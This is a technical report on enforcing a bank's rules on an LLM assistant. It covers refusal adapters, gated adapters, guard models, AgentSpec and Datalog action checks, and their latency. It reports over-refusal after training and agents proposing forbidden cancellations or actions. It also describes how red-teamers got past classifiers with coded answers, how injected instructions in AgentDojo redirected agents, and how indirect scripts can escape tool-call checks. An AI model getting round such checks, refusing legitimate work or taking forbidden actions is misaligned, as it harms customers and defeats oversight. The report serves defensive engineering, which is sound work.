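An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. If the second task needs r_ft of them, fitting it takes priority, since its signal is much stronger than the noise. The excess, Δ = r − r_ft, goes into reducing noise, and the most effective way to do that is to delete the strongest directions of the base solution. Let those directions have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Deleting the top Δ of them loses this share of the base capability:

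(σ₁² + … + σ_Δ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≤ Δσ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = Δ/D

D is the stable rank of Θ_base, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call its intrinsic dimension. So the damage is at most the excess rank divided by the dimension of the base capability, apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks.

With an excess of 3 and a dimension of 118.5, the loss is at most 2.5%. With a dimension of 15.5 it could reach 19%, and with 1.2 the bound guarantees nothing. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simulations of these three dimensions, a wide range of ranks worked well for both tasks at 118.5, only a narrow range did at 15.5, and none did at 1.2. A companion result shows that r can also be too small, because the adapter cannot learn the new task if that task's own dimension is much larger than r.

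The theory is a clear reason not to choose a high rank just to be safe. But a developer cannot use it to choose a specific rank, because it assumes a linear model trained to convergence, and because Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer that reasoning has a high dimension without measuring it.

### Where the advantage stops

If the theory is right, adapters should work less well when the capability to preserve is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning, and the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They attribute this to instruction following being lower-dimensional than reasoning. But the model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model they tested, which could be part of the explanation. Their conclusion covers only reasoning models, so a bank with an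 ordinary instruction-tuned assistant can't rely on it.

They also left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, because they thought these need other defences. They did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones either. A model could refuse far too many of those and still keep its scores on competition mathematics, which looks nothing like a request for help with a crime. Even if a model violated the rule on none of the 310 StrongREJECT requests, the 3/n rule would show only that its true violation rate is probably below about 1%.

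### Stopping and checking for side effects

Training software can save a copy of the adapter after every epoch for the developer to choose from. More training does not reliably make the adapter better or worse. López-Ávila and colleagues saved up to twelve copies per run and found that later ones could refuse fewer harmless prompts while giving more harmful answers elsewhere. The bank should therefore measure violations and over-refusal for every copy on a development set, choose the copy with the best combination of the two, and then run the reserved test once on that copy.

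Capability tests can hide the side effects that developers use them to find. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a standard programming benchmark started each of the model's answers with a sentence announcing a working script. This led their fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would often have refused the task. The researchers removed the sentence so that refusals would count.

*CLEAR* (2026) shows how large the side effects can be on an instruction-tuned model. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 261,559 examples, about half of them harmful, updating either all its weights or only a rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices per layer. They measured how often the model gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests, how many safe XSTest prompts it refused, and its accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). The last row gives the results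 for their own method, which adds a gate to the adapter.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% | 66.76% |
| All weights trained | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.34% | 63.86% |
| Ordinary adapter | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72% | 64.18% |
| Adapter with gate | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46% | 63.62% |

The ordinary adapter eliminated harmful answers on this test but lowered the mathematics score by more than 8 points, almost as much as training all the weights did. This drop is consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's warning about instruction-tuned models, but it could equally be due to the higher rank, the choice of attention matrices or the much larger data set, since no experiment varied these one at a time.

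### Applying the adapter only when it is needed

An ordinary adapter alters the model's computation for every request, including those that have nothing to do with the rule. In *CLEAR*, a gate controls how strongly the adapter acts:

y = Wx + g(h)(α/r)BAx

Here x is the input to an adapted matrix, y is the output, and h stands for the hidden states that the original model computes from the prompt. The system processes the prompt with the adapter off and averages the hidden states from three middle and later layers. A small neural network turns this average into a score g between 0 and 1. The system then generates the answer, using the same g for every adapted matrix and every token. The adapter has no effect at g = 0 and its full effect at g = 1.

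The gate and the adapter are trained together. The gate is trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with extra weight on deceptive ones, and a penalty applies whenever a harmful prompt does not score higher than a harmless one by a set margin. The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts with safe answers. This data would make an ordinary adapter more likely to refuse harmless prompts too, but the gate is supposed to suppress the adapter on those prompts.

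The gate has a consequence for deployment. If g were a constant c, the formula would become

y = (W + c(α/r)BA)x

and the developer could merge the adapter by storing the matrix in brackets. With a varying g, no single matrix will do. Consider the word "fund" in two prompts, one with g = 0.1 and the other with g = 0.9. In the first layer of a Llama model, the word enters the adapted matrix as the same vector x both times. A stored matrix M would have to give the same output Mx both times. The gated adapter gives two outputs that differ by 0.8(α/r)BAx, which is zero only if the adapter does nothing to that word. A gated adapter therefore has to stay separate from the weights, and whoever controls the server can leave it out.

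On Llama, the gate recovered most of the lost mathematical ability, with a score of 73.46%. This is 7.1 points above full fine-tuning and 6.7 above the ordinary adapter. Harmful answers fell from 32.25% to 0.50%, but the gated model had the lowest MMLU score of the four. Compared with the ordinary adapter, the gate raised the smaller Gemma-2-2B's GSM8K accuracy from 38.2% to 41.6%, but also raised over-refusal from 4.4% to 9.6%. Training the gated Llama model took about five hours on one GPU, while the ordinary adapter took a little over three.

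The gate is in effect a hidden-state probe that strengthens an adapter where other probes would block a request, so it can make the same mistakes they do. If a forbidden prompt gets a low score, the adapter barely applies the trained rule. The system also computes the score only once, before the answer begins, so the gate can't respond to an answer that starts as general information and drifts into a recommendation.

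### From broad refusal to one company rule

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Zhang, and *CLEAR* all trained models to refuse many kinds of serious harm, which the starting models had usually learned something about already. Investment questions are generally harmless, and the bank wants its assistant to answer most of them. To follow the advice rule, the adapter therefore has to learn a new distinction between the investment questions it should answer and those it shouldn't.

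López-Ávila and colleagues studied a rule of this kind, under which Qwen3-8B should refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same politics. They trained a rank-32 adapter on about 40,000 forbidden requests paired with refusals. By the fourth epoch, refusals of forbidden political requests had risen from 9.47% to 84.75%. The share of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks, which had little to do with politics, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, the model had learned to refuse in general, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

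To reduce refusals of legitimate requests, the researchers trained the model on pairs of requests, much like those in the bank's test. They took a forbidden request and generated a harmless one on the same topic with a different purpose. On 1,539 new pairs, a model trained without harmless counterparts refused 32.94% of the legitimate requests, while a model trained with about 5,000 of them refused 4.16%. Refusal of the forbidden requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. That would be a good trade for most businesses, but the model still broke the rule on about 12% of forbidden requests, with nobody deliberately trying to make it do so.

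A developer can therefore use an adapter to install refusals for a narrow rule too, but has to teach the rule's boundary separately. Scale AI's profiling tests also show that a model can be trained to stay within such a boundary. The Multiverse evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model, and the guard model that filtered the training refusals also judged the refusals in the test. The researchers did not compare their adapter with the same model given the policy in its prompt, which is the first comparison a bank should make.

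Company rules often have exceptions and conditions too. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial business policies and varied how deeply their if-then conditions were nested. They trained models on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples and replaced the policy in the prompt with a short identifier. Performance dropped by up to 46% as the conditions went from one level deep to three. Further training on the policy text, on questions about it and on simulated cases for the hardest conditions improved performance by up to 22% on complex policies. Models given the full policy in the prompt also did worse as policies became more complex, with Qwen3-32B succeeding in 83% of tasks under the simplest policies and 11% under the most complex.

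Suppose the bank allows its assistant to discuss particular funds only with customers who have completed a suitability assessment within the past year. Training the adapter on the whole rule would be a mistake, because ordinary code can look up the assessment and its date and decide whether the restriction applies to the customer. The adapter then has to learn only what counts as advice.

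## Building a check that runs alongside the model

The advice adapter reduces violations but does not eliminate them, and it does nothing about refunds. The bank therefore also needs code that checks refunds and a classifier that checks advice, both running while the assistant is working.

### What information a check has at each point

| Point | Information available | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
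| Request | The customer's message and the conversation so far | Refuse, or pass the customer to a person |
| Hidden state | The model's activations as it reads and writes | Stop the answer, or send the exchange to a stronger classifier |
| Answer | The text, ideally together with the request | Withhold, replace or cut off the answer |
| Proposed action | Tool name, arguments, database records, earlier events | Block the call, ask for approval, or give the agent a reason |

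A check on the request runs before the assistant has written anything, so it can block questions the assistant would have handled properly. For example, it might turn away customers who ask whether to put their savings in the bond fund, when a well-trained assistant would have explained the charges and declined to choose for them.

A check on the answer alone lacks the context of the request. "Most people go for the second one" could be a recommendation or a remark about card designs. Anthropic met a more serious version of this problem with *Constitutional Classifiers*, its filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it with coded answers that looked harmless without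 the request. The new version replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. People hired to break the old system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. With the exchange classifier, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two cases are too few to make that ratio precise.

If the assistant displays its answer word by word, the customer may read a recommendation before the check stops it. The bank can avoid this by holding each answer until the check finishes, but the customer then waits longer.

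### The refund rule in AgentSpec

A proposed action is easier to check, because it arrives as typed fields. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger (the event that starts the check), a list of predicates and an enforcement, which the system carries out only if every predicate is true. The refund rule could look like this:

```
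rule @refund_limit
trigger issue_refund
check
    total_refund_over_500
    !matching_approval_exists
enforce
    stop
end
```

The bank's programmers write the two predicates as ordinary functions. The first uses the running total for the purchase, and the second checks the approval system for a matching record. The exclamation mark means "not".

Suppose a customer has already received a $150 refund on a $900 purchase and asks for another $300. The agent proposes an `issue_refund` call for $300. This matches the trigger, so the system holds the call and evaluates the predicates. Total refunds would be $450, so the first predicate is false. The rule doesn't apply, and the system sends the call to the payment server.

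The next day the customer asks for $100 more and says a manager has agreed. This would bring the total to $550, so the first condition is true. The approval system has no matching record, so the second condition is also true. The rule applies, so the system ends the agent's task and the payment server never receives the call. If a manager had recorded an approval, the second condition would be false and the customer would get the money.

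AgentSpec also offers three milder enforcements: asking the user to confirm, having the model reconsider, and running a preset action. The bank should avoid asking the user to confirm here, because the user is the customer and would be approving their own refund. A preset action that sends a manager an approval request before the stop would be more helpful than a stop alone.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and the rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs it tried to run. Of the 333 programs the rules flagged, the researchers judged 58 safe to run. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. The rules reduced this to zero in every category, but the robot's success on safe tasks also fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Driving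 software with the rules in place obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results apply to dangers that someone has anticipated.

### Turning a written policy into rules

The refund rule fits in one sentence, but customer-service policies can run to hundreds of lines. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* expresses them in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule draws a conclusion when all the facts on its right-hand side hold. One of the airline rules looks roughly like this:

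Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), LookedUp(r), not MayCancel(r)

The airline cancellation rule blocks the agent from cancelling a reservation it has looked up unless another rule permits the cancellation. These exceptions cover business-class tickets, flights the airline has cancelled, bookings less than 24 hours old, and insurance claims for health or weather. Some facts used in the airline rules come from the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for checked bags. The retail rules rely more on records, such as how the customer originally paid for an order.

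The researchers enforced these policies on tau2-bench, the same benchmark of simulated customers that Im used. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not the system enforced it.

| Tasks completed successfully | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
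| Airline, average | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, average | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of model and airline task in which the system blocked at least one action. Success in those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it was 84.8% with and without enforcement. The benefit also varied by model, and Gemini's average on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

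Stricter policies can reduce an agent's usefulness much more. The researchers enforced a policy about where the values in each tool call came from, and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile instructions hidden in documents try to redirect an agent. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

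The researchers wrote the airline policy by hand. They also tried having a language model translate it, in four steps:

1. The model splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes Datalog rules for each, so that every requirement has a rule and every rule a requirement.
2. A back-translator, which receives the rules without the original text, describes each one in English, and the system compares this description with the requirement.
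3. The system checks the rules' assumptions about tools and message formats against recorded conversations.
4. A model judge reads the written policy and decides whether each action in those recordings was allowed. The rules are revised until they give the same verdicts, apart from any judge labels found to be wrong.

They ran this process five times and tested each resulting policy in 15 trials on three new tasks. The hand-written policy succeeded in all 15 trials, and the translated policies succeeded in 10 to 15. Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. One cause was a mistranslated insurance clause, which required a health or weather reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on insurance.

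The fourth step could not have revealed this mistake. The recordings contained only three proposed cancellations, all of them forbidden, so a rule against every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts on all three. Testing a translated policy requires legitimate twins, just as testing a trained model does. The translator and the judge were also the same underlying model, and if both misread a clause in the same way, their verdicts would still agree.

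Back-translation finds many errors but not all. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied it to access policies and detected 26 of the 31 errors left after translation, or 24 with a judge from another model family. The missed errors were dropped conditions or wrong object names that left the wording close to the original. An example would be losing "without approval" from the refund rule. Someone at the bank should therefore compare the conditions and names in every rule with the sentence it came from. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a deterministic system can still make incorrect decisions if a rule is wrong or lacks an exception, and that it will make the same ones every time.

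Rules that a model writes from examples can be too narrow or too broad. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the coding agent and the robot. Some of the coding rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. One robot rule was meant to prevent pouring liquid onto the wrong things, but it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

### When blocking an action helps with the task

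Blocking an agent's actions can make it more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains why this happens on the airline tasks. The benchmark's cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. If the agent cancels a ticket it should have left alone, the tool returns no error and the conversation looks normal, but the database is wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent errors like this.

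The researchers added four gates, small functions that check the proposed call against the database and allow or reject it. One gate checks whether a reservation may be cancelled, one checks baggage charges, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%, in a repeat with 750 new trials. The share of tasks completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. As in the Datalog study, most of the gain came from tasks where a gate rejected something. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 trials, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16, because the gate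 checked the booking record while the agents relied on what the customer said.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but stronger models also propose forbidden changes. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. That result comes from five trials per task without a replication, and the confidence interval for the gain extends almost to zero.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task:

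| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it was ordinary code written from the same policy document. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A bank should measure false blocks separately for each rule, because a good average can hide a rule that only does harm.

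A correct block doesn't always lead the agent to complete the task either. On one task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five trials. Explaining the block helps. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 114 attempted violations. The outcome was correct in 86 when the agent was told which rule it had broken and how to comply, but in only 27 when it received a generic error. Explanations may also account for part of the improvement that Reddy and colleagues found. For a blocked refund, the bank could return "no approval on record for a total above $500; request one first", which also makes the assistant less likely to tell the customer that the money is on its way.

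The gates didn't help in the benchmark's retail half, where success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks. The drop could be due to chance, although a bug in a gate also blocked some corrected calls. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so the gates mostly repeated existing checks. This may also be why Datalog enforcement added only about one percentage point there. If the bank's payment server already enforces the refund limit, a second copy of the rule in the agent's software may add little benefit and may introduce new bugs.

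Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open, so if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids extra false blocks in an experiment, but it would be a poor choice for refunds. If the approval system went offline and the predicate crashed, every large refund would go through. The bank should instead block the call and pass the customer to a person.

### Missing facts and unguarded routes

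A correct predicate can still give the wrong result if it runs on incomplete information. Suppose the assistant proposes two $300 refunds on the same purchase at the same moment. Each check may find no earlier refund, calculate a total of $300 and allow the call, so the customer receives $600. *Formal Policy Enforcement* acknowledges a similar weakness: its system can decide before it has recorded all concurrent events. The bank can prevent the double refund by having the payment server check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

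Facts drawn from conversation are less reliable than records. In the failed cancellation task, the predicate that checks for a reason did not match the customer's phrasing. The hand-written policy had the same gap but allowed the cancellation on other grounds. The bank should base its predicates on database fields wherever possible.

Some rules also depend on facts that their text leaves out. Zheng and colleagues analysed the instruction files that developers of 64 software projects wrote for coding agents. About 74% of the rules that software could in principle check were incomplete by themselves. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

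A check on tool calls can also miss actions that an agent takes indirectly. It will stop a coding agent that asks to commit its changes, but it may miss a script the agent wrote earlier that makes the commit when it runs. Zheng and colleagues therefore enforce rules in the operating system, which handles a program's actions however the agent started it. They tested this on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, with rules that a language model had written from the task descriptions. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and the system stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside services that the system did not monitor. The system also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

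The bank's equivalent of the operating system is the payment server. A limit enforced there applies to the refund tool, the goodwill-payment tool and any tool added later, as long as they pay through that server.

A check on actions does not cover what the assistant writes. When the system from *Formal Policy Enforcement* was combined with a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent, the only attacks that still achieved their goal on AgentDojo made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. The agent could do that without a tool, so the system had nothing to block. The bank's advice rule is also entirely about what the assistant writes.

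### Guard models for the advice rule

A guard model typically scores each text on how likely it is to break the rule, and the bank blocks any text that scores above a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of violations that the guard detects) but also raises the false positive rate (the share of acceptable text that it blocks).

A general-purpose guard is unlikely to be good enough. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested several on 930 queries about financial impartiality, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a popular stock-market fund). Under their standard policies, Llama Guard 3 detected 32% of these queries, AEGIS 5%, Llama Guard 1% and ShieldGemma none. With an expanded policy, ShieldGemma detected 73%, but expanded policies also significantly increased false positives for ShieldGemma and Llama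 Guard 3.

These guards are old, and newer ones that read a written policy may do better. The low figures are understandable, because developers built these guards to detect content such as violence and hate speech, and a question about a fund is harmless by that standard. The bank can train or instruct a guard with the same pairs of forbidden and legitimate cases that it uses for its adapter. It should have the guard check the answer together with the request, because its rule restricts what the assistant recommends and customers are still free to ask.

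A guard doesn't have to be a separate model. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, built one from a low-rank adapter on the chat model itself, so that it could run on phones without room for a second model. The system uses the weights in two ways:

- To write an answer, it switches the adapter off and uses W, so the chat model behaves exactly as it did before.
- To check a text, it switches the adapter on and uses W + (α/r)BA. It also replaces the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a probability of harm.

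An adapter can therefore be a runtime check. What matters is whether the developer uses it to change the answers or to classify them.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the guard added about 10 million weights, whereas Llama Guard 3 is a separate model with 8 billion. The researchers trained and tested their guard on different parts of BeaverTails, a collection of labelled questions and answers. It detected 88% of the harmful test examples, compared with 52% for Llama Guard 3, but it also flagged 15% of the safe ones, compared with 3%. Part of the difference may be because the researchers used Llama Guard 3 as released, without training it on BeaverTails' labels. Both guards did poorly on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations from a public chatbot, so the bank should test any guard on conversations from its own customers.

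### Accuracy in a deployed system

The most detailed public figures for a guard in large-scale use come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. Its successor has two stages. A hidden-state probe monitors every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only escalates exchanges to the second. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

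Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They called a vulnerability serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
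| Small classifier, then larger one | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The older design's refusal rate is 0.073% in the table but 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The newest system's rate is about a third lower than the first figure, or slightly more than an eighth of the second. But it is slightly higher than the rates of the two designs in between.

The lowest vulnerability rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. By the 4.7/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the oldest system. The testers spent over 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions, so it is evidently hard to break. But we can't tell from the table alone how much harder it is to break than the others.

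A bank shouldn't expect to refuse as few as 0.05% of requests. Very few Claude users ask anything close to a question about weapons, so almost all of Anthropic's traffic is easy to classify. But many of a bank's customers ask about money, so a guard for investment advice will often have to classify borderline requests.

### How often the model and the check fail together

Suppose the trained assistant breaks the advice rule on 2% of forbidden requests, and the guard misses 5% of forbidden answers in its own test. A violation reaches the customer only if both fail:

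P(both fail) = P(assistant violates) × P(guard misses, given that the assistant has violated)

If the errors are independent, the second factor is 5% and the result is 0.1%. Out of 10,000 forbidden requests, the assistant answers 200 and the guard lets 10 of those answers through. But if the guard misses half of the assistant's actual violations, 100 get through, or 1%, even though the figures from the separate tests are the same. In the worst case, the guard misses all 200 and adds no protection.

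The adapter and the guard are unlikely to fail independently. The guard's test probably included blatant recommendations, which are easy to detect. Training has already stopped the assistant from making most of those, so its remaining violations will tend to be subtle and harder for the guard to detect. Using the same labelled examples for the adapter and the guard makes the problem worse, because a mistake in the bank's definition of advice affects both. A customer deliberately trying to get a recommendation will also keep looking for phrasings that get past both.

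Checks that work in different ways can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Their findings concern the overlap between two checks, but the bank needs to know the overlap between its guard and its assistant.

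The bank can measure the guard's miss rate directly by running the finished assistant on new forbidden requests with the guard's blocking turned off, having people identify the violations, and counting how many the guard would have missed. If 2% of the requests lead to violations, 3,000 requests produce about 60. If the guard misses 30 of those, the margin of error on its miss rate is about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a miss rate of 50% from one of 5%.

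The bank should count false blocks for the combined system too, because they add up. If the assistant refuses 4% of legitimate requests and the guard blocks 1% of its acceptable answers, almost 5% of customers with a legitimate question leave without an answer.

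## Measuring what each placement costs in time and computation

A customer who asks the bank's assistant about a fund waits for the model to write its answer, for any separate adapter to do its extra arithmetic, and for any check that must finish first. In published measurements, the added delay ranges from a fifth of a millisecond for a check in code to most of a minute for a check that calls another model.

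### Three measures of delay

Time to first token runs from the arrival of the request to the first token of the answer. In this phase the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once. Time per output token is the average time for each token after the first, and the model has to produce these one by one. End-to-end delay covers everything until the customer has the complete answer:

end-to-end delay = time to first token + further tokens × time per output token + any checks and tool calls the answer has to wait for

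Someone reading an answer as it streams mostly notices the time to first token, because at either 20 or 30 ms per token the text arrives faster than anyone reads. An agent preparing a refund can't send a half-written tool call, so the time per token matters too.

### Why a merged adapter adds nothing and a separate one does

A merged matrix W′ has the same shape as W, so the model performs one multiplication, W′x, as before. Gowda, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *zFLoRA* that a simple implementation of a separate adapter performs four operations in sequence: Wx, Ax, B(Ax) and the addition of Wx and B(Ax). The three extra operations involve very little arithmetic, but graphics processors are built for large multiplications and handle a series of small ones inefficiently, partly because they may have to copy intermediate results to and from memory.

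The researchers, who work at Samsung, timed three Llama models on an NVIDIA H100 processor. They sent one request at a time and put rank-32 adapters on every linear matrix in every layer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the average delays were:

| Model | First token, no adapter | First token, separate adapter | Each later token, no adapter | Each later token, separate adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
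| 1B | 11.5 ms | 25.3 ms | 2.5 ms | 3.8 ms |
| 3B | 19.6 ms | 36.6 ms | 4.6 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 8B | 35.2 ms | 50.1 ms | 7.5 ms | 10.1 ms |

The adapter for the 8B model had about 1% as many weights as the model, yet it made each token take a third longer. Across all the models and prompt lengths, Gowda and colleagues found that adapters made the first token take 1.3 to 2.5 times as long and later tokens 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

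The relative slowdown is smaller for larger models, and for the first token it is also smaller for longer prompts, because the useful work grows faster than the overhead. A model with many more than 8B parameters may therefore lose less than a third of its speed, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not test batches that mix different adapters, which a hosting provider would run.

A bank could probably avoid most of this delay by adapting fewer matrices. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained refusals into a 14B model by adapting only the up-projections, and found in a separate test that adapting 16 of the 48 layers was nearly enough. An adapter that combined both restrictions would modify 16 of the model's 336 linear matrices (seven per layer). If the delay is proportional to the number of adapted matrices, a 33% slowdown would fall to less than 2%. The bank would have to time its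 own adapter to check this estimate, and test whether the adapter still enforces the rule.

The penalty can be much larger on a phone. On a Samsung Galaxy S25+, the 1B model took 163 ms to produce its first token without a separate adapter and 518 ms with one. The chip's software could not swap adapter weights efficiently, so the researchers had to supply them as inputs along with the prompt.

Gowda and colleagues note that merging an adapter when a request arrives and removing it afterwards also causes significant delays.

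### Fusing the adapter with the original matrices

One way to save an operation is to stack A underneath W and multiply both by the input at once:

[W; A]x = [Wx; Ax]

The processor then multiplies by one slightly taller matrix instead of two separate ones. But it still has to multiply Ax by B and add the result, and the delay remained large in a simulation of a single layer.

*zFLoRA* removes these two steps by changing where the halves of the adapter go. The model's representation of each token gets r extra numbers, which pass from layer to layer. Some matrices have extra columns that take these numbers as input, and others have extra rows that produce them. Each adapted matrix still needs only one multiplication. The model widens the representation once before the first layer and narrows it once after the last.

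On the 8B model with 1,024-token prompts, this fused adapter took 35.8 ms to produce the first token and 7.6 ms for each later one, almost the same as with no adapter. Its average accuracy was also close to that of ordinary adapters. On commonsense questions, a 7B model scored 75.9% with the fused adapter and 76.0% with the ordinary one. Some individual results were worse. On school mathematics, the 1B model scored 43.4% with the fused adapter and 48.1% with the ordinary one. None of the tests involved refusals or rules.

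A fused adapter has a different structure from an ordinary one, so a developer has to train it in that form. It also can't serve a batch of requests that need different adapters. It would suit a bank that runs its own model with one rule adapter, but the bank could simply merge an ordinary adapter instead.

### Switching the adapter on late

A separate adapter causes another delay if the system switches it on in the middle of a conversation. In each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and uses them to retrieve information from that token when it processes later ones. The server caches these vectors so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values, so if the base model has already processed 4,000 tokens, the server can't reuse the cache and has to process all 4,000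 again.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen token onwards. If that token is number t, the keys are

Kᵢ = xᵢW for i < t, and Kᵢ = xᵢ(W + Δ) for i ≥ t

where xᵢ is the representation of token i, W is the matrix that produces keys, and Δ is the adapter's change to it. The values work the same way. Everything before t is identical to what the base model computed, so the adapter can use the existing cache. A short sequence of tokens marks the point of activation. One of the adapters in the study used four, so after a 4,000-token conversation the server would process 4 new tokens before the adapter could respond, where an ordinary adapter would need 4,004.

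Late activation is most useful for checks. Elesedy and colleagues built their guard from an adapter on the chat model, and an ordinary adapter used this way has to reprocess the conversation before judging it. Greenewald and colleagues timed a similar arrangement on seven models of up to 14 billion weights, in which the base model wrote a 256-token answer and an adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. Late activation made the adapter's step two to seven times faster with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts. Several adapters can also share one cache, so a bank could check an answer against five rules without processing the conversation five more times.

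Averaged over seven tasks and four models, ordinary adapters were more accurate by 0.6 percentage points, a difference well within chance, although individual results varied widely in both directions. The researchers also trained a detector for jailbreaks that rely on social manipulation. On data sets not used in training, the late-activated version caught 86.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless prompts, while the ordinary version caught 89.8% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. The bank would have to decide whether the time saved is worth missing a few more attacks.

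Late activation helps little when an adapter is on for the whole conversation, as the bank's advice adapter would be, because an ordinary adapter then builds its own cache from the start and never has to discard it.

### Checks in code

Deterministic checks are the fastest. Wang and colleagues found that AgentSpec took an average of 2.83 ms to evaluate a rule's predicates for the coding agent and 1.11 ms for the household robot. Loading a rule took another 1.42 ms. The coding agent's runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average, so a hundred such evaluations would lengthen a run by about 1%.

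In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) reports even shorter times for a program that intercepts the actions of agents on a developer's own computer and allows them, blocks them or asks the user. Decisions took 0.2 ms on average and 0.75 ms at most, but the test covered only 14 actions. The program handled 13 of them correctly. The other was a command to delete a temporary folder, which the program blocked when it should have asked the user, because the start of the command matched a rule against deleting the entire disk.

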